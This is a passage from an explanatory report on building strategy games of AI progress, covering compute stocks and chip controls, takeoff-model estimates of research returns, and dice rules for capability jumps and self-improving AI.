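| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 | 16–20 | 2–3 |

In a game with a dozen three-month turns, a chip factory ordered on the first turn does not open before the game ends. Only the factories that exist at the start matter, which makes Taiwan hard to replace.

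Actual delays vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. The large sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. Getting electricity can take longer than construction. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* reports that developers in the United States wait an average of four years for a utility to deliver power, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. An umpire could roll a die to set each data center's delay, or let a government player shorten it by speeding up permits.

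Renting avoids the delay, but it only moves chips from one player to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a game, Anthropic's player would gain the rented chips at once and xAI's would lose the use of them. Letting players rent chips that nobody owns would remove the shortage from the game.

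A player may also raise capital from investors, so the umpire needs a borrowing limit. A successful model makes raising money easier. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute. An August 2026 analysis of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading companies. The industry as a whole is closer to its limits. Investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in. It seems reasonable to let a leading company borrow freely in a one-year game but to make money harder to raise in a five-year game.

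### Stock, flow and Taiwan

Existing chips are a stock, and newly made chips are a flow that adds to it. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and produces 3 more each month, or 3% of the stock. If missiles destroy 80 units, the same monthly production is 15% of the remaining 20. Within seven months, the factories would produce more compute than survived the attack.

In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's compute. Taiwan suddenly became more important because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the remaining stock. One player pointed out that a similar shift could occur without any fighting. If researchers found a much more efficient AI design that ran only on a new kind of chip, the old stock would lose much of its value. An umpire could represent this by halving every team's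 compute stock and leaving production unchanged.

A blockade has the opposite effect, since it stops production but leaves existing chips running. If the world starts with 100 units of compute and a blockade stops all production for a year, the world ends the year with 100 units instead of 136. Researchers have 26% less compute than they would have had, but no less than when the blockade began. This supports the Intelligence Rising facilitators' view that disruptions slow AI without stopping it.

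The real flow of new chips is larger than in this example. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Chip makers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year. Sales in the last quarter were therefore about 1.3 million a month, or around 7% of the stock. At that rate, a year-long blockade would leave the world with about 44% less compute than it would otherwise have. If an attack destroyed 80% of the chips, a month's production would equal a third of what remained.

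### Setting the starting stocks

A designer can turn the 20 million H100-equivalents into 100 game units of 200,000 each.

| User | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Game units |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | 8 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | 6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) | 5 |
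| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million (0.55–0.7 million) | 3 |
| China | About 2 million | 10 |
| Everyone else, and chips not yet running | About 12 million | 59 |

The figures for the five companies are Epoch AI's median estimates with 90% confidence intervals. China's figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so an analyst should try several values for China.

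Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch AI's list of large chip clusters, gives a similar figure for China. It puts China at 10.8% of the tracked capacity and the United States at 77.6%.

These numbers go out of date fast. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again that year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's stocks to quadruple. If that happened, OpenAI would start a game set at the end of 2026 with about 12 units out of 100 instead of 9.

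The game also has to record who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, own 71% of the world's compute. A lab that rents chips loses compute through no fault of its own if the owner goes bankrupt or a missile hits the data center.

The location of compute matters because some sites are enormous. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data center with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Destroying Colossus 2 would therefore eliminate as much compute as destroying 14 sites like Huawei's. The United States has far more chips to lose, but an enemy needs fewer missiles to destroy each unit of its compute.

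A large stock of compute also gives a team bargaining power. In the AI Futures session with the missile strikes, China's player wanted an international pause and was willing to put everything into closing the compute gap. But the player had little to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't want to stop.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Suppose AI workers multiply a company's research staff by ten, but the company has the same number of chips for experiments. Research may hardly speed up, because the new researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Or they may choose their experiments so carefully that they need fewer of them.

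Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this formula:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is research compute, *L* is the labor of humans and AI workers, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is close to 0, research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions, so extra labor is useless without extra chips. When σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

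The table shows how much research effort grows when labor increases and compute stays the same. Compute and labor start at 1, and γ is one half.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the labor | A hundred times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | ×1 | ×1 |
| 0.5 | ×1.8 | ×2.0 |
| 1 | ×3.2 | ×10 |
| 2.58 | ×4.6 | ×35 |

At 0.5, even unlimited labor can only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly toward chips, the two are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58. They then considered the case where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that case, each experiment becomes more expensive over time even though computing power gets cheaper, and the estimate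 falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions.

The two estimates rest on the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data on experiments are especially weak because Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, and they applied it to every company in every year. The results could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed over time. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham, they call their findings on substitution inconclusive.

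Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also find the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion in AI progress if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, but it is unclear whether experiments need this. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, though researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and may get better at it. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

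The uncertainty matters because labor could become plentiful quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, if an AI with expert research skills needed as much compute to run as current AI models. At that rate, 1% of those chips would provide the equivalent of about 200,000 researchers, far more than any AI company employs. A game that counts only workers would make a company with that many unstoppable, so the designer has to decide how much the need for experiments limits automated research. The models offer little help with this decision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the limits set by compute for experiments and training to future research.

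Simple versions of both cases work with the talent dice from Intelligence Rising:

- **Fixed proportions:** the company rolls as many dice as it has researchers or experiment chips, whichever is lower.
- **Substitution:** the company multiplies researchers by experiment chips, takes the square root and rounds to the nearest whole number of dice. This is the formula with σ = 1 and equal weights.

Suppose a company has 6 units of researchers and 2 of experiment chips, and needs one success. The original rule ignores chips, so the company rolls six dice and has a 91% chance. With fixed proportions it rolls two dice, for a 56% chance, and with substitution it rolls three, for a 70% chance. If AI workers then raise its research staff to 24 units, its chance stays at 56% under fixed proportions, but under substitution it rolls seven dice and has a 94% chance.

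Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth, so an umpire could secretly pick one at random at the start of the game. Players would have to work out from their results whether to buy chips or run more AI workers, as real companies do. An analyst should run the game under both rules.

### Chip controls

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them.

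In a game, this rule affects who can use existing chips. Suppose a Chinese company uses 4 units of its own and rents 6 from a data center abroad. The data center's owner applies for a license, and the US government player decides whether to grant it. If the player refuses, the Chinese company drops from 10 units to 4 on the next turn, and the owner can rent the other 6 to an American company. A chip export ban works more slowly, because the company keeps all 10 units and loses only future deliveries.

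If the company has 6 units of researchers and uses half its chips for experiments, losing the license cuts its experiment chips from 5 units to 2. With fixed proportions, its chance of success per turn falls from 87% to 56%, so the average time to a success rises from 1.2 turns to 1.8. With substitution, its chance falls only to 70%. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Doubling is a larger slowdown than either rule produces here, although Moonshot may depend more on rented chips than the company in the example.

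The Chinese player could rent small amounts of compute from many data centers, which might keep each contract below the level that counts as significant. The umpire would have to decide what that level is. The player could also smuggle in a unit at a higher price, with a die roll to see whether the authorities catch it. The odds of success should be fairly high if smuggling really supplied a third of China's compute.

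Buying Chinese chips takes much longer. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Huawei's shipments at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of a game unit. At that rate, replacing the 6 lost units would take Huawei's entire output for more than two years. More capital would not quickly solve this, because Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

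The US player can also loosen the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so the shipment would be worth 15 game units and more than double China's starting stock. Even if the umpire allows this as a single policy action, the chips should arrive over several turns, and China's player should need somewhere to install them.

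## Using takeoff models to set the pace of research

A company can also get more research out of the chips it already has. If its researchers find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many AI workers to look for the next improvement. A takeoff model estimates how AI progress accelerates once AI does this research. Past trends alone aren't enough to make this estimate, because they come mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research.

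### How better software becomes more research

Most takeoff models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. Suppose A is the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how many AI workers it can run on a fixed stock of chips, and E is its research effort. Chan and colleagues use this version:

change in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

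Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β determines how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better.

As long as humans do all the research, better software doesn't increase research effort E, so growth slows unless the company keeps hiring. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because the company can run twice as many AI researchers when its software is twice as good. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises over time if λ is greater than β.

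The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, the extra AI workers can't keep up with the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

In the simplest case, where λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose r is 1.5, which makes β 2/3. When the software doubles, the company has twice as many AI workers, but further improvements are about 1.6 times as hard to find. Research therefore goes about 1.26 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 79% as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months.

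| r | First four doublings, in months | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | Never |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Never |
| 1.1 | 6, 5.6, 5.3, 5.0 | 88 |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | 26 |
| 1.9 | 6, 4.3, 3.1, 2.2 | 19 |

For other values of λ, Chan and colleagues derive a ratio of 2^(β−λ) between one doubling and the next, which reduces to the simpler formula when λ is 1.

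### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, where progress would fade.

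Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for AI training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck emerges.

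Part of that speed comes from the high λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Other models don't allow this, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. A designer who copies a value of r from a paper should therefore copy λ as well.

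Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers. They divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method Cunningham and colleagues describe as well. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for the period after ChatGPT's release, the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's research effort, a weighted mix of staff and compute, grew slightly faster. That puts r at about 0.96. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year if it includes every part of the system. Using that estimate in the same calculation would raise r to 2.0. A designer could therefore justify a game in which progress fades or one in which it explodes, depending on what they count as software.

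### Where the models differ

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has worked on several of these models. In a 2025 analysis, he and Daniel Eth assumed full automation and examined whether progress would then accelerate. His 2026 work with economists adds hardware research and the wider economy. According to Chan and colleagues, he and the economists found that progress could become explosive even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough.

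In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI criticizes Davidson's earlier models and a 2025 model from the AI Futures Project for measuring all research in a single unit. Under this assumption, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

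Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone leave the tasks that still need humans as a bottleneck, and capability gains alone spread a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. His baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of draws, though he warns against treating that figure as a probability.

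A game can copy this structure with two research tracks and let the weaker one set the pace. Players would then have a real choice about where to assign their researchers, which they wouldn't have with a single value of r.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a different problem, which is that the standard equation predicts infinite progress by a specific date when r is above 1. With an r of 1.5 and a first doubling of 6 months, that date is 29 months away. Ord argues that modelers have neglected the generation time, which is how long AI takes to go around the feedback loop once, such as the months it takes to design and train a better model. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any date, so progress can't become infinite, however large each improvement is.

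Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Progress would speed up as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and it would finally level off near some limit. A game based on this account needs a maximum pace, which the standard equation doesn't supply.

Designers who use both kinds of paper also need to check how each defines r. Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, so the example with an r of 1.5 has an r of 1.33 in Ord's notation. The threshold is 1 in both.

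### A printed table of research multipliers

The simplest way to use a takeoff model in a game is to print a list of milestones and give each one a research multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI assistance than without it. In a three-month turn, a company with a multiplier of 4 makes as much progress as its human researchers would alone in a year.

A multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same moment, so it can rise much faster than the pace of progress. In the example with an r of 1.5, three doublings of software give the company 8 times as many AI workers, so the multiplier is also 8 times as high. But by then further improvements are 4 times as hard to find, so progress is only twice as fast as at the start.

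Tadepalli's model gives an upper limit for each milestone. If AI can do a share *s* of the research work and AI labor is unlimited, the multiplier can't exceed:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks. It ranges from 0 to 0.83 in Tadepalli's calculations, with a baseline of 0.61.

| Share of research work AI can do | Highest multiplier if σ is 0 | Highest multiplier if σ is 0.61 |
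|---|---|---|
| 25% | ×1.3 | ×2.1 |
| 50% | ×2 | ×5.9 |
| 75% | ×4 | ×35 |
| 90% | ×10 | ×367 |

A game set in late 2026 might start near the first row. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Suppose a company has reached the 50% milestone, and the designer sets each further milestone at 12 months of research at the human pace. With a multiplier of 2, a three-month turn provides 6 months of progress, so the company reaches the 75% milestone after two turns. Its multiplier then rises to 4, and it reaches 90% one turn later. If the designer uses the other column, the company passes both milestones in its first turn. That choice takes away two turns in which the governments in the game could have acted, even though nobody has measured the multiplier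 well.

Players can read a printed table and plan around it, which suits a teaching game. But the table doesn't account for anything the designer left out. If a government forces the company to switch off half its AI workers, for example, the umpire has to decide which row applies.

The AI Futures Project's exercise, which followed the *AI 2027* forecast in Adler's session, appears to work similarly. AI is already speeding up research considerably on both the American and Chinese sides when play begins, but the project's public description doesn't include any multipliers or a rule for how they rise. It also leaves open whether players can change the pace, for example by bombing a data center, or whether the facilitator decides this case by case. Anyone reproducing the exercise would have to ask the project for these rules or invent them.

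### A spreadsheet that updates every turn

A spreadsheet can recalculate the pace after every decision. For a company with fully automated research, each turn needs only one formula:

doublings this turn = starting pace × (share of AI workers on research)^λ × A^(λ−β)

Suppose turns last three months, software starts at 1, and the starting pace is half a doubling per turn. As before, λ is 1 and β is 2/3. By the start of the fourth turn, a company that puts all its AI workers on research has software at 3.2. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 3.2^(1/3), or 0.74 doublings, for the fourth turn, which raises the software to 5.4. If the player moves half the AI workers to safety research for that turn, the software reaches only 4.2.

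The value of r determines how much such caution slows research in the long run. The table compares a company that always puts all its AI workers on research with one that always assigns half to other work.

| r | AI workers on research | Software level after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | All | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | Half | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | All | 5.4 | 205 |
| 1.5 | Half | 2.1 | 5.9 |

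When r is 0.7, the cautious company is behind by a factor of about 2 after two years and might still catch up. When r is 1.5, it is behind by a factor of 35. Players in the game with the higher r would probably conclude that no company can slow down alone without falling too far behind to catch up. That conclusion comes largely from the designer's choice of r.

Turn length also affects the result, for the reason Ord identifies. The spreadsheet adds new AI workers only between turns, so each turn acts as one generation. In the example with an r of 1.5, the software reaches a level of 205 after two years with three-month turns and 86 with six-month turns. With continuous updates, it would reach about 2,300. A designer can avoid this by choosing the generation time first and updating the workforce on that schedule, whatever the turn length.

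Choosing one generation time is hard because AI can improve itself in several ways. Ord notes that redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues point out that a training run can take three months or more, so three months is a reasonable starting point for a game about new generations of models.

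A spreadsheet takes more work to run than a printed table because someone has to enter every team's choices. Players who can't see the formula may also feel that the computer is deciding the game. An umpire can reduce both problems by letting players change only one input, the share of AI workers on research, and by showing them the predicted result before they commit.

### A secret value of r

Since nobody knows whether r is above 1, the umpire can draw its value from a deck of cards before play. A simple deck has four cards, with values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 1.9. Progress then accelerates in half of all sessions, about as often as in Tadepalli's simulations. Players know which values are in the deck but not which one was drawn.

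Suppose the umpire draws the 1.5 card and the first doubling takes two three-month turns. At the start of the third turn, the company asks its researchers when the software will double again. The true answer is 4.8 months. If the umpire reports this, the players can work out which card was drawn, because the other cards would give 8.1, 6 and 4.3 months.

Real companies don't get such exact answers, so the umpire should add an error. If the report can be off by up to 30% in either direction, the company might hear "5 months", which is possible with any card except 0.7. The company can then rule out a slowdown but can't tell whether progress is steady or accelerating, and it must decide whether to warn the government. A rival that has heard a different number may sincerely disagree about the danger, so the two can argue about evidence as well as interests.

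The umpire should also decide in advance when the acceleration ends. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. A second hidden card could set the software level at which this happens, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 times the starting level. Otherwise, players who work out that r is high can predict the rest of the game.

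As with a shuffled technology deck, an analyst could give each card to several groups before moving to the next, then check whether groups behave differently when r is high. If the groups sign the same treaties with every card, the analyst can report that without knowing the true value of r.

### Thin data and large differences

One objection to all these methods is that they turn weak evidence into exact dates. In the first table of this section, lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 delays the tenfold speed-up by more than three years. No existing estimate of r is precise enough to distinguish those two values, and most can't rule out a value below 1.

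Better data could move the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill's count of language model papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Their figures for OpenAI exclude academic work, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. But AI companies were buying far more chips during the years these estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to better software may depend on that growth in compute, which would make the true r lower. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need chips and the stock of chips stays fixed, the effective value of r could be only a third as large, which would put all their estimates below 1.

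The equation itself may also be wrong for this purpose. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a takeoff, the number of AI researchers could grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation does not limit how many of them can work in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress if their number rises fast enough. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

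*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) makes a related criticism of *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will improve itself to superintelligence within a few years. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If that remains true, a company with millions of AI workers but few spare chips would miss the most valuable discoveries, which supports the fixed-proportions rule for chips and researchers.

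The AI Futures Project also treats the later part of its scenario as uncertain. It starts the exercise in April 2027 because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", so nearly everything players experience falls in the uncertain part. The project also offers at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario.

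These problems make takeoff models poor tools for predicting when a breakthrough will happen, but a game can still use them to keep its rulings consistent. Two companies that make the same move from the same position get the same return, and anyone who disagrees can change r and run the turn again. An analytical game should include at least one value of r below 1 and one well above it.

Some measurements would improve the deck or the spreadsheet more than others. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. The results could help a designer decide how much to slow research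 in the spreadsheet when a company runs short of chips.

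## Sudden capability jumps and self-improving AI in game rules

A spreadsheet built on a takeoff model produces a smooth curve, but players who see it only once a turn may think AI capabilities have suddenly jumped. A real break in the trend looks the same to them, as does an advance that a company made months ago and kept secret. The designer needs to know which of these the rules produce, because players can guard against each in different ways.

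Long turns make steady exponential growth look sudden. If the time horizon doubles every 135 days, it grows 42-fold in a two-year turn, so a government that planned for AIs with a 12-hour horizon faces AIs with a 500-hour one. Three-month turns would spread the same growth over eight increases of about 60% each, and the government could react after any of them.

Nuclear weapons were a true break in the progress of explosives, one that would look sudden in a game with any turn length. According to Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The study behind Grace's post, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), equates this jump with roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

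An advance that a company makes gradually can seem sudden to everyone else if the company hides it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its loss record on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and placed the bend in February, nine months before publication. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with less than 0.02 at the old rate. Outsiders had been using some of these models all along, so only the measurement was secret. In a game, a company could hide the model too. With three-month turns, its rivals would then learn of the advance three turns late unless they had a spy or an inspector inside the company.

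### How often trends break

AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have jumped, collected data on them and measured how early each advance arrived:

years early = (new value − last value) / old gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, reached 600 units five years ago and is now 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so it came 95 years early.

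The AI Impacts study found 88 jumps of at least ten years across 20 of the 38 trends it covered. Sixty-three events caused them, but only ten produced a jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Neither of its two AI cases had a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, although the study had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

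The ten-year cutoff is too coarse for many AI games. An AI system that arrived three years early wouldn't count as a jump in the study, but in a game with three-month turns it would arrive 12 turns early.

Some of the ten events changed the pace of progress as well as setting a record. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material broke the record in 1987, and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Faster progress did not follow the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. It never filled its cargo holds, and Grace's impression is that about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. A designer therefore has to decide whether a jump moves a company forward once or also speeds up its later progress. If companies normally climb one level a turn, a company that gains four extra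 levels at once and a company that doubles its pace will both have climbed eight levels after four turns. After that, the company with the doubled pace is ahead.

A jump can also be limited to one ability. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph was much faster than ships for short messages, but a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. An umpire who announces a jump should say what the AI has become better at.

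In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is a small jump in one ability, and a single model can't show whether the rate of progress also changed. Seven months is more than two turns in a game with three-month turns, but less than a third of a two-year turn in Intelligence Rising, whose players would probably never notice the jump.

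Anthropic's general capabilities may have both jumped and started growing faster. METR rejected the claim that a one-time jump alone explains their recent rise. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump with Mythos fits METR's graph well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep.

METR's analysis shows that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Nine months at the new rate equal about 5.3 years at the old one. By AI Impacts' measure, OpenAI would be about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend, well short of the ten-year cutoff.

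It isn't clear how much this change affects what AI can do. Techkoll reports that METR sees no matching break in two indexes of AI capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. The acceleration also looks larger because the earlier pace was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

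In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a simpler cause for the steep slope, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If this is right, the slope should flatten once the backlog runs out, and a game that extended it for another five years would badly overstate progress.

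Self-improvement isn't the only explanation for faster progress on capability indexes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. Evidence of acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but on one of its four measures, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fit best. A designer could double a company's pace once when it adopts a new method, in the abilities that the method improves.

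### Research that speeds up research

Intelligence Rising has a small, one-time gain of this kind, the unit of talent that comes with General Language Model. For a company with six units, the extra one raises the chance of success on the next project from 91% to 94%, assuming the project needs one success. Teams can also spend their budget on hiring talent, so a profitable product can pay for more research, but they have only two actions a round in total.

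To represent self-improving AI, a designer could let each success add a permanent die to the pool. If 5s and 6s succeed, the pool grows by a third each turn on average. The growth rate rises if the target also gets easier, from 5 or higher in the first turn to 4 or higher in the second and 3 or higher in the third. The table shows the average number of dice at the start of each turn. The first column assumes that General Language Model succeeds in the first turn.

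| Turn | One-time gain | Every success adds a die | Every success adds a die and the target eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.7 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 14.2 | 20 |

With a fixed target, progress resembles a takeoff model in which r is 1. The easing target resembles an r above 1, and a target that gets harder each turn would resemble an r below 1. The six-sided die also limits the pool's growth to doubling each turn, which happens once every roll succeeds.

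Lowering the target number as turns pass is a mistake in a game about self-improvement, because a company's odds improve even if its research has failed. It makes more sense to lower the target when the company's own dice pool reaches a certain size, such as to 4 or higher at 8 dice and 3 or higher at 12. A company with average luck still goes from 6 dice to 8, then 12, then 20.

Players can foresee this kind of jump by counting dice, which gives governments a chance to act early. The main danger is a runaway leader. Suppose two companies start with six dice each, and in the first turn one gets four successes and the other gets none, so they now have 10 dice and 6. If both have average luck for the next two turns, they reach 25 and 12, because the leader also gets the easier targets first. The gap has grown from 4 dice to 13, mostly because of one roll.

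In a teaching game, that can leave half the players with nothing useful to do. A rule in Intelligence Rising could shorten that wait, because a team wins if it leads every other team by 3 points in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn. A company that turned its research lead into products could end the game that way. Limiting dice to the number of experiment chips slows the leader without ending the game.

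An analyst may want to keep the runaway leader, because real AI research might produce one, but should still rerun the game without a target that gets easier.

### Tables with rare, large results

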